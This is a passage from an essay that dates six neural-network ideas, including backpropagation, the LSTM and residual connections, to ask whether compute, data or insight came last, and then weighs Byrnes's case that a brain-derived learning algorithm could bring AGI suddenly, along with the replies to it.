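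The transformer suited GPUs better than the LSTM did, but it would probably have outperformed the LSTM even on hardware that suited both equally. The MIT experiments measured its advantage in FLOP, which doesn't depend on how well a method suits a chip.

Hooker's clearest example of an idea that hardware may have held back is the capsule network, a 2017 design for recognizing objects. Its units work in groups that vote on whether the parts they detect belong to one object, which should help the network handle rotation and the arrangement of parts. A 2019 paper that she cites found that its operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but extremely slowly on GPUs and on Google's own AI chips. The hardware may have held back a good idea, or capsule networks might be a mediocre idea that would disappoint on any hardware. Hooker admits that such questions are hard to answer because nobody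 can rerun history with different chips.

### Six ideas and their last ingredients

A comparison that includes computing power requires a date for each ingredient, and the table gives these dates for six ideas. The date for compute is when enough became affordable for the idea's first clear success or for a test that would have shown its value.

| Idea | Published | Compute | Data | First clear success | Lag | Last ingredient |
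|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified linear unit | 1969 | about 1998 | 1998 | 2012 | 43 years | Acceptance |
| Backpropagation | 1970 | about 1985 | before 1970 | 1989 | 19 years | Compute and acceptance, close together |
| Residual connections | 1988 | about 2013 | 2009 | 2015 | 27 years | Training recipe |
| Experience replay | 1991 | about 2008 | 2013 | 2013 | 22 years | Belief in deep networks, or data |
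| LSTM | 1997 | about 2008 | 1991 | 2013 | 16 years | Compute |
| Capsule networks | 2017 | unclear | 2009 | none so far | 9 years and growing | Unknown |

The compute dates are estimates, and every entry in the last column is a judgement. The rectified unit is the clearest example of an idea that needed little compute but was still adopted late.

The starting date of 1970 for backpropagation is the year of Seppo Linnainmaa's master's thesis. According to Yuxi Liu's essay *Backstory of Backpropagation*, the thesis was in Finnish, dealt with rounding errors in long calculations and had almost no citations before the 2010s. Paul Werbos worked out the method for neural networks around 1971, but his committee at Harvard rejected it as a thesis topic. He got his doctorate in 1974 by using it to fit a model of nationalism to political data. He also built it into a statistics program at MIT, so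 a working version was available there 12 years before the method became popular.

A simplified picture of the brain helped hold back backpropagation, the most important learning method in AI. Backpropagation needs units whose output changes smoothly, but most early researchers used units that were either on or off because they believed real nerve cells worked that way. Werbos showed Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, recordings in which a cell's activity varied continuously. By Werbos's account, Minsky replied that "everybody knows a neuron is a 1-0 spike generator" and that nobody would believe two outsiders who contradicted the biologists.

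Minsky later gave a different reason, that the method typically took 100,000 repetitions and the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow. This can be checked against the digit reader of 1989, which trained in three days. If comparable computers had doubled in speed every 20 months, the same run would have taken 16 days in 1985, about six months in 1979 and more than four years in 1974. If everyone had accepted Werbos's method in 1974, a useful digit reader might have come three or four years earlier than it did, but hardly 15.

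Even people who knew about backpropagation took time to accept it. David Rumelhart reinvented it in 1982 and described it to Geoffrey Hinton, who objected first that it would not work and then that it would get stuck in poor solutions. In 1983 Terrence Sejnowski tried it and found it about ten times faster than the method he and Hinton preferred. Hinton changed his mind after struggling with that method for more than a year. He asked the research group for volunteers to program backpropagation, but nobody offered, so he wrote the program himself in a weekend. Skepticism among informed researchers had caused a delay of about three years, even though a test took only a weekend.

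**The LSTM.** In 1991 Sepp Hochreiter found that the error signal in backpropagation tends to fade over many steps, which explained why networks that read long sequences learned badly. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the LSTM to prevent this and published it in 1997. The success date of 2013 comes from Mnih and colleagues, who list recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM, among the designs behind the breakthroughs in vision and speech. That date is late, because an LSTM had already won contests in reading connected handwriting in 2009.

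A rough calculation suggests that computing power held back the use of LSTMs in speech recognition. Training an LSTM with four million weights on ten hours of speech, divided into 100 steps a second, takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for 50 passes through the recordings. This would have taken a good computer of the late 1990s almost three years. A graphics card of 2008 could have done it in a few hours at a third of its maximum speed, or in a few days if the LSTM used the card inefficiently. Recordings of newspaper articles had been available since 1991, and the idea was already in print.

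**Residual connections.** A residual connection carries a layer's input around the layer and adds it to the output, so the layer only has to learn the difference between the two. It adds almost no computation. Its publication date is the most arguable in the table. Liu finds such connections in a 1962 book by Frank Rosenblatt, an early builder of neural networks, but Rosenblatt did not train with backpropagation, so they could not do what they do now. The table's date, 1988, is that of a network with "short-cut" connections that the encyclopedia article *Residual neural network* lists as a precursor. *Who invented deep residual learning?* (Schmidhuber, 2025) gives a timeline of the idea. Other accounts also connect it to the LSTM, whose memory cell does something similar over time. Highway networks extended the principle to ordinary layered networks in 2015.

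Later that year, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, used the connections to win the ImageNet contest with networks of up to 152 layers. They had noticed that adding layers to a good network made even its training error worse, which should not happen because the extra layers could pass their input on unchanged. The table gives their error rates on ImageNet when the network gets one guess per image.

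| Layers | Without residual connections | With residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

Residual connections made almost no difference at 18 layers but reduced error by 3.5 percentage points at 34. AlexNet had eight layers, so anyone who had tested the idea by 2012 would probably have found little benefit. The method used to estimate AlexNet's training compute gives about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the 34-layer network, seven times AlexNet's total, which implies that the necessary compute became affordable in about 2013.

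But compute was not the only obstacle. The problem also appears on CIFAR-10's tiny images, where a 56-layer network did worse than a 20-layer one, and such runs need far less compute. He and colleagues explain that networks with tens of layers could not begin to learn until researchers had better initial weights and techniques such as batch normalization, which dates from 2015. Once people could train networks deep enough to show the problem, the solution followed within a year.

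Residual connections may not have been necessary for training very deep networks either. *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (2016) reports that competitive very deep networks were not very difficult to train without them, although the connections made training much faster.

Hassabis and his co-authors traced experience replay, in which a program learns again from its stored moves, to theories of the hippocampus. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020) likewise attributes the technique's inspiration to the hippocampus's reactivation of recent experiences, citing a 1994 study. The dates do not support this for the original invention, because Lin (1991) had already tested experience replay in *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, presenting it as a way to speed up slow learning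 methods.

DeepMind took experience replay from Lin for its game-playing program. Mnih and colleagues give three engineering reasons for using it: each experience can be used in several updates, random sampling breaks up the similarity between successive moments of a game, and the program is less likely to fall into a feedback loop in which its current behavior determines what it learns next. Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, had studied the hippocampus, so biology may have encouraged the team to take an existing method seriously.

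Discouragement caused much of the delay after 1991. Around that time, a neural network learned to play backgammon better than people, but the same approach did less well at chess, Go and checkers, and many researchers decided that backgammon was a special case. Others then showed that Q-learning with a neural network could become unstable, and most of the field moved to simpler methods with better convergence guarantees.

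The Atari program needed only modest computing power. Its network takes about three million multiply-adds per screen, and it learned from ten million frames with at most one update per frame and 32 stored moves per update. If each move takes about four times the work of a single pass through the network, the total is at most 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, roughly a sixtieth of AlexNet's. A graphics card from 2008 could have done that in several hours, apart from running the games. The program also used the GPU code that Krizhevsky had written for AlexNet, and it appeared 14 months after AlexNet's results. People seem to have needed AlexNet's example more than faster chips. The data came last by Wissner-Gross's dating, but the Arcade Learning Environment runs games from around 1980, and a determined group could have written similar software sooner.

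### What the six cases add up to

Among the five ideas that succeeded, compute became affordable an average of six years before the success, or four years excluding the rectified unit. The data became available at least 12 years before, on average. Wissner-Gross found the opposite order, with data arriving last. Five cases with estimated dates cannot overturn his result, which rests on six cases with debatable dates, but they show that it depends on which successes one picks. He chose public demonstrations on particular tasks, each of which needed its own data, whereas the ideas in the table are general methods that could be tried on whatever data existed.

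The average lag of these ideas is about 25 years, but it depends heavily on when we say each idea began. Dating backpropagation to 1986 and residual connections to 2015 cuts the average to 17 years, while dating them to 1970 and 1962, respectively, raises it to 31.

Reinvention causes a deeper problem with these dates. Rumelhart did not know of Linnainmaa's or Werbos's work, and few people read Rosenblatt's book for its connections. If the people who finally made an idea work had not learned it from the first publication, that publication probably made no difference to the date, and the lag measured from it is not evidence of slow uptake. Reinvention suggests that capable people tend to rediscover such ideas once they need them. That favours the readiness view, though the rectified unit and experience replay are exceptions, because researchers could have tested both with useful results years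 earlier.

Lists of breakthroughs leave out unused ideas, which could change the comparison. Capsule networks may succeed in 2040 on different chips, which would give them a lag of 23 years, or they may never succeed. Hippocampal replay has been only partly adopted. The 2013 program sampled its memories uniformly, and AI researchers began to favour the more useful ones in 2015. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) argue that replay lets the brain give more weight to experiences that matter for its goals. However, *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (2020) describes evidence that the hippocampus also replays events in an order its internal model predicts, rather than the order in which they happened, and notes that replay in AI could not yet imitate this. Measuring how often such findings are eventually adopted would require listing the ideas published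 in a given year, say 1990, and following all of them, including the failures.

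## What the evidence implies for neuroscience and the timing of AGI

The long wait between the neocognitron and AlexNet suggests that a discovery about the brain changes the date of AGI only if suitable hardware already exists. If compute is short, even a correct idea has to wait, as Fukushima's neocognitron did. If compute is plentiful but an essential insight is missing, finding that insight a year earlier brings AGI a year earlier. An idea may also have to wait when compute is plentiful, because the available chips are slow at the operations it needs.

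The rule is too strong even when compute is scarce, because some discoveries reduce how much is needed, as convolution did for vision. Suppose a finding about the brain cut the training compute for AGI a thousandfold. By Barnett's figures, the computing power a dollar buys has recently grown about 1.3 times each year, so cheaper hardware would take 26 years to give the same benefit. At the pace before 2010, when it doubled every 20 months, that would have taken 17 years, so such a discovery saves more time when chips improve slowly.

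### Is compute still short?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a forecast known as biological anchors. She used biological quantities to guess how much compute it would take to train a machine to match people, then estimated when somebody would pay for it. Her lowest anchor was the computation a human brain does from birth to adulthood. Her highest was all the computation nervous systems did during evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

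A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), an essay on how suddenly AGI might arrive, put one human lifetime of computation at roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The commenter estimated that this would cost $200,000 in 2025 and expected the price to fall to $30,000 by 2030. The table applies the 2025 price to other amounts of computation.

| Basis for the estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost at 2025 prices |
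|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess for a brain-like algorithm | 2 × 10²² | $13,000 |
| One human lifetime | 3 × 10²³ | $200,000 |
| GPT-4, trained mostly in 2022 | 2 × 10²⁵ | $13 million |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | $7 × 10²² |

The last sum is hundreds of millions of times the world's yearly economic output. If evolution is the right guide to how much computation AGI needs, hardware rules it out for the foreseeable future unless someone finds an enormous shortcut, whereas if a lifetime is the right guide, a university group with a good grant can already afford one training run. Two commenters argued about which is closer. One called evolution extremely inefficient, and the other replied that it also had far more data than a single life provides. Neither argument narrows the gap of 17 orders of magnitude by much.

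Cotra's median date was around 2050. In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast and found that it had misjudged algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed about every two to three years. Halving every two and a half years would cut the compute needed about fivefold between 2020 and 2026. Halving every eight months, the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, would cut it about 500-fold. Even the much slower rate that Gundlach measured at a fixed model size, 1.6-fold a year, would cut it 17-fold.

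The error shows that a fixed, brain-based estimate of the computing power needed for AGI leaves out how new methods change that requirement. Cotra allowed for this with a smooth yearly rate of improvement, which is reasonable for many small advances. But it doesn't account for one large discovery about how brains learn, which Byrnes thinks is the last ingredient for AGI.

### Byrnes's case for a missing insight

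The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes believes that it runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections. One reason to think so is that the plan for the whole brain has to fit into a small genome. Another is that people invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the six layers do. Some come with simulations, but Byrnes considers these toy models without practical use. A learning algorithm that can do everything people do certainly exists, since the brain has one, but Byrnes thinks nobody has found it yet.

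Byrnes's compute estimates come from his earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He starts from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who estimated that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses each second and that imitating each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP. Byrnes narrows the first range to 10¹³–10¹⁴ and takes one FLOP per signal, which gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. He then lowers the estimate by perhaps another factor of 100, because a program that uses the brain's method does not have to imitate its cells. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers much faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. Byrnes does not justify the size of the factor of 100.

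He also argues that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of an RTX 4090, the best gaming card of early 2023. He gave 75% odds that one gaming PC with that card could run a human-level AI at human speed.

*Foom & Doom 1* extends the claim from running such an AI to training it. Byrnes expects training from scratch to need about one consumer gaming GPU and a thousandth of the compute developers were using for language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's total is 2 × 10²² FLOP, or about 44,000 times AlexNet's. His figures are consistent, since thirty years at 10¹² FLOP per second come to about 10²¹ FLOP, which an RTX 4090 at its maximum speed would finish in five months. Byrnes guesses that a single card would take many months, but he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre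 GPUs and finish in a couple of weeks.

A thousandfold saving from a change of algorithm would have a precedent. Extrapolation from the MIT experiments puts the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at a few thousandfold at the largest scale of 2023. But the extrapolation is long, and the figure applies to very large runs, while Byrnes needs the saving at small ones.

Byrnes's most unusual prediction is that once the new approach does anything clearly relevant to AGI, it will need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the same progress takes millions of person-years. Byrnes thinks this stage would last two years at most, and possibly a single training run. He says it will begin in "probably 5 to 25 years", which from 2025 means 2030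 to 2050, but adds that nobody knows.

He expects the last stretch to be short because a brain-like system would learn less like a language model and more like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, so they become useful quickly and then, he argues, run out of people to imitate. Getting a program like AlphaZero to the level of a skilled person takes a lot of work, but going beyond that takes little more. So most of the research on a brain-like system would happen before anybody outside the field noticed it.

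Byrnes also thinks that once people understand in outline how the brain figures things out, 100,000 existing papers on its details will become useful almost at once, because anyone who gets stuck can look up how the brain solves the problem. On his account, the decades of neuroscience that Subutai Ahmad complained AI had ignored were unusable without the central idea, so reading the findings more diligently would not have helped. The neocognitron's rectified units were in the same position until they became useful in networks trained by backpropagation.

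### Does the record support him?

If Byrnes is right about compute, the hardware has been ready for some time. The $39,500 that the Kentucky cluster cost in 2003 would have bought 2 × 10²² FLOP by about 2021, assuming prices fell 1.3-fold a year to their 2025 level. Rectified units, the LSTM and the three other dated successes came an average of six years after compute became affordable, so a gap of five years since 2021 is not suspicious. Those ideas were already in print, and one that nobody has yet thought of could easily take longer.

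A research programme also needs more than one affordable run. Fifty failed attempts at $13,000 each would cost $650,000, which a company could easily afford but is a lot for a group with an unfashionable idea. This is a milder form of Gwern's trap, since small-scale tests cost far less than in the 1990s.

Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear many years after they become possible. He offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a redesigned baseball bat of 2025. The rectified linear unit is a better example because it comes from AI. But it improved an approach that already worked, while Byrnes predicts that a field with billions of dollars to spend has overlooked a whole approach.

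The history of convolutional networks is evidence against a short last stretch between a clearly relevant algorithm and AGI. Convolutional networks were clearly relevant by 1996, when AT&T's cheque reader went into large bank machines, but AlexNet came 16 years later. Byrnes could answer that those years were mostly a wait for compute and labelled images, and that his algorithm would need little of either. That answer is fair but incomplete, because part of the wait was for a training recipe, which a brain-like algorithm would also need.

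### Replies to Byrnes

In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he expects a weak version of any new approach to come first. It might be a thousand times less efficient than the brain, and people would run it in large data centres, perhaps combined with language models. He therefore thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, somebody with a much bigger cluster would have a system that automates large parts of AI research. If he is right, the new insight would still matter, but its effect would be gradual and the groups with the most compute would benefit first.

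Greenblatt also disputes the AlphaZero comparison. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, went from about the strength of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat better than the best between the fifteenth and fortieth hours of one training run, with less than a threefold increase in compute. He thinks this progress looks misleadingly fast, partly because the final version was larger and seems to have needed more compute to reach the same levels. He estimates that going from skilled human play to far beyond the best human play takes 30 to 300 times as much compute, which he calls very small in some ways and "not that small" in others.

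He gave about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. He gave about a 10% chance of a sudden algorithmic jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate AI research. These are one person's guesses from 2025, but they show that someone can take the possibility of a missing insight seriously and still expect it to matter less than Byrnes does.

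Another commenter argued that because evolution works in small steps, each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. There might be 20 such parts, each hard to discover, and a machine with half of them would be a modest AI. A further commenter compared copying the brain to copying a steam engine. Engineers developed the steam engine from simpler engines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. The neocognitron fits the evolutionary argument better, because it was an incomplete copy of the cortex that did something when it appeared, and others improved it over the next three decades.

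A more basic objection is that current AI may not be missing anything. One commenter quoted Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, as saying that machine learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter added that several newer designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, which would be odd if a much better design were close at hand. But those designs learn from the same text in much the same way, so they are poor evidence about how well an algorithm that learns differently would do.

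### How soon a new approach could matter

Alexander arrives at similar dates without assuming anything about the brain. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), he responds to people who think AGI must be far away because language models are the wrong approach. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that anything lasting t years so far will probably last about t more. The chance that it ends within the next s years is s / (t + s). The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally large advance is one in four within three years and one in two within nine.

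| Size of the advance needed | Years since the last one | One chance in four by | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 2029 | 2035 |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 2031 | 2042 |
| Multi-layer network (1967) | 59 | 2046 | 2085 |

Alexander stops at deep learning because he expects AGI to use neural networks and probably deep learning as well. The last row applies his rule to the next landmark back on his list, which moves the date for a 50% chance of AGI by more than 40 years. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on how different the missing insight is from today's methods. The rule also doesn't take neuroscience into account, so it would give the same dates even if all brain research stopped.

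His more useful argument is that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which nobody would have to repeat. The compute figures support this. All the experiments in the transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and GPT-4, trained mostly in the year ChatGPT came out, used 500,000 times as much. At the rate that Sevilla and colleagues measured after 2010, that growth would take more than nine years. A laboratory that believed in a new method in 2030 could immediately give it as much compute as GPT-4 used.

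Scaling did not take up all of the five years, though. Alexander also dates training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers to 2022, so some of the time went on finding a method. A new approach would need methods of its own, and nobody can say in advance how many. Still, if Alexander is mostly right, the lag for a neuroscience finding that language-model companies could use would be much shorter than the historical average of about 25 years, because AlexNet's lag included decades of waiting for chips that are now in data centres.

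### When the chips are the wrong kind

Those data centres contain GPUs, which are fastest when they multiply large, full blocks of numbers. Brains work differently in at least three ways that researchers have tried to copy. Nerve cells send brief pulses, or spikes, instead of continuous values. Most nerve cells are quiet at any moment, so activity is sparse. Synapses seem to learn from local signals rather than by backpropagation.

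GPUs are inefficient at simulating spiking neurons. Carlsmith's figures imply that an average synapse carries a signal between once a second and once every ten seconds, so a program that updates every synapse each millisecond does 1,000 to 10,000 updates per signal. It can skip the idle synapses, but then it has to fetch scattered numbers from memory, which is slow. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* passed on an unchecked estimate from OpenAI's o3 model that it would take 5,000 GPUs to use as many connections per second as a brain does. The estimate appears to assume 10¹⁵ signals a second. With Byrnes's lower count, it falls to between 50 and 500 GPUs, which is too many to run at home but affordable for a company.

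How much the mismatch matters depends on how closely the program copies the brain. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that generally ran at 3 megahertz. A program that reproduced the console perfectly struggled to run at full speed on a PC a thousand times faster, but programs that reproduced it well enough to play the games ran on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. He also suspects that some of the brain is a workaround for poor hardware. In his view, the cerebellum, which has half of the brain's neurons, exists largely to make up for slow nerve signals, and a chip would not need it.

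AI's most successful borrowing from the brain was a loose copy. Fukushima's cells output firing rates instead of spikes, which is why the design ran on ordinary computers and later on GPUs. Sparse activity has also reached AI in a form that suits GPUs, since mixture-of-experts models leave whole blocks of the network idle. The case that hardware delayed adoption is weakest for local learning. Fukushima's own learning rule was local, and GPUs can easily apply such rules, which save memory because the program need not store each layer's activity for a backward pass. If a known local rule trained large networks as well as backpropagation does, researchers could have found this out on the machines they have.

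Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate nerve cells and synapses, are a more direct test of the idea. In 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, a system of 1,152 such chips with 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, installed at Sandia National Laboratories. It draws at most 2,600 watts, but a human brain has roughly 800 times as many synapses or more. In 2023 IBM reported that its NorthPole chip, which keeps memory next to the processors as the brain does, recognized images with about 25 times less energy than a GPU made with comparable technology. NorthPole runs ordinary networks trained elsewhere, so its advantage is efficiency. Companies still trained the leading models of 2026 on GPUs and similar chips.

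These results fit the view that spikes mainly save the brain energy, and that machines with ample power can do without them. They also fit the possibility that spiking networks perform well only at a scale no neuromorphic machine has reached. The same uncertainty applies to capsule networks and to any other idea that may have lost the "hardware lottery", meaning that it failed because it didn't suit the available hardware.

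If a brain-derived method proved its worth in small tests, a lack of suitable chips would probably not delay it for long. By Hooker's figures, developing a new chip takes two to three years and costs less than MIT FutureTech's estimate for one training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Proving the method's worth is harder, because the tests would have to run on hardware that makes it look slow. No company would pay for such tests in the 1990s, but several could today if they had a reason to work on something other than language models.

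### Language models may arrive first

Byrnes acknowledges that most people who work on AI safety expect language models to lead to AGI. If they are right, a discovery about the brain would need suitable hardware to change the date of AGI, but even a correct discovery that suited the hardware perfectly could leave it unchanged.

Byrnes wrote in 2025 that language models would never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help, and that "we'll find out one way or the other quite soon". In *My AGI safety research* (December 4, 2026), he repeated that the brain's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful.

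Progress since 2025 has made that position harder to hold. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forum post from August, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished the video game Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps spread over months. In June the company's Fable model finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, close to the time a ten-year-old would need. The post estimates that the child's brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and that the model uses perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so one second of the child's thinking takes as much computation as about 2,500 tokens. Training a language model still takes far more computation than a child's brain performs while growing up, but running one is no longer clearly less efficient than running a brain.

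Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* adds an economic reason why a new approach might have to wait. He argues that while more compute keeps improving language models, the leading laboratories will not risk betting on anything else. If the improvement stops, he expects them to spend a few months trying the proposals they already have, and progress to resume from where it left off. If he is right, a neuroscience discovery made in 2027 would go unused until language models stalled.

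This argument assumes that a new approach needs the leading laboratories. AlexNet did not need them, because two gaming graphics cards were enough to train it. Byrnes expects the next approach also to come from outside them, from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their code. But he expects it to struggle for money and attention until it can do something that language models cannot, which gets harder as those models improve every few months. Slow uptake explained only a small part of the neocognitron's delay, but it could matter more for an idea that has to compete with a method that already works.

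Alexander may overstate how single-minded the laboratories are. They have people and compute to spare for side projects, and a thousandfold saving would be worth more to them than to anyone else. His argument is more convincing for ideas that look mediocre at small scale, because a laboratory would have no early reason to switch to them.

### AI as a source of insight

Byrnes had to explain why a rich and crowded field would have missed a simple idea for so long. In *Foom & Doom 1* he compared the idea to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Nobody had found a proof, even though it would bring a million-dollar prize and lasting fame. He wrote that if companies had spent billions on the problem for a decade, they might have solved it, but "not necessarily." He also thought the proof might turn out to be elegant.

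That still looked like a good example in August 2026. Anthropic had asked Claude to work on the hypothesis, and Claude failed but produced a new result about prime numbers as a by-product. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he said he found "working with Claude" (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Dozens of people had compiled the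 code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separate checking programs had accepted it.

Claude wrote out steps of the proof and also contributed, with Alpöge, to the insight behind it. In Alpöge's account, as summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with an easier version of the problem and then moved to a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Byrnes was also partly right about elegance. Within a week, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*, Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, a 99.6% reduction, though it is still much longer than a page.

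The proof weakens Byrnes's argument that language models would not discover the new approach to AI themselves. He expected them to remain helpful tools like search engines and programming libraries, which do not contribute the crucial step in a proof that mathematicians had sought for 167 years. Before the proof, Ruthenis wrote in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* that if language models can do conceptually new mathematics without limit, they may be able to do conceptually new work in general, including inventing improvements to AI that lie outside deep learning.

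Mathematics is a favourable case, however. A program can check a proposed proof quickly, so a model can make a great many attempts and keep what works. To check a proposed learning algorithm, somebody has to train it, and small tests can mislead. How far the success in mathematics carries over therefore depends on how much compute the tests take, and Byrnes's estimate of that compute is hard to reconcile with his dates. If a complete training run takes a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then the compute that trained GPT-4 would be enough for a thousand full-sized trials, each lasting a couple of weeks. An AI system that proposes algorithms could search quickly under those conditions, and 25 years would be a long time for it to fail. If training takes as much compute as it does for today's language models, the search is slow, but then Byrnes is wrong about the gaming card.

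The same development changes the dispute between readiness and insight. When insight came only from people, adding machines could not produce much more of it. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on whether researchers and compute can replace each other, but both cover firms where people did the research. Once a model supplies some of the ideas, more compute yields more ideas as well as larger training runs, so a shortage of insight becomes partly a shortage of compute.

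AI models may speed up the use of published neuroscience findings more than the production of new ones. Zador and colleagues blamed slow adoption on how few people know both brains and engineering, and a model trained on both literatures removes much of that obstacle. Published findings may soon be tested thoroughly, which took decades for the rectified linear unit. If they contain what Byrnes is looking for, researchers could find it well before 2030, the earliest year in his forecast. If they don't, someone has to make new measurements on living brains. Ahmad estimated that the recording for a single finding takes two or three years, so an experiment that starts in 2027 would report around 2030.
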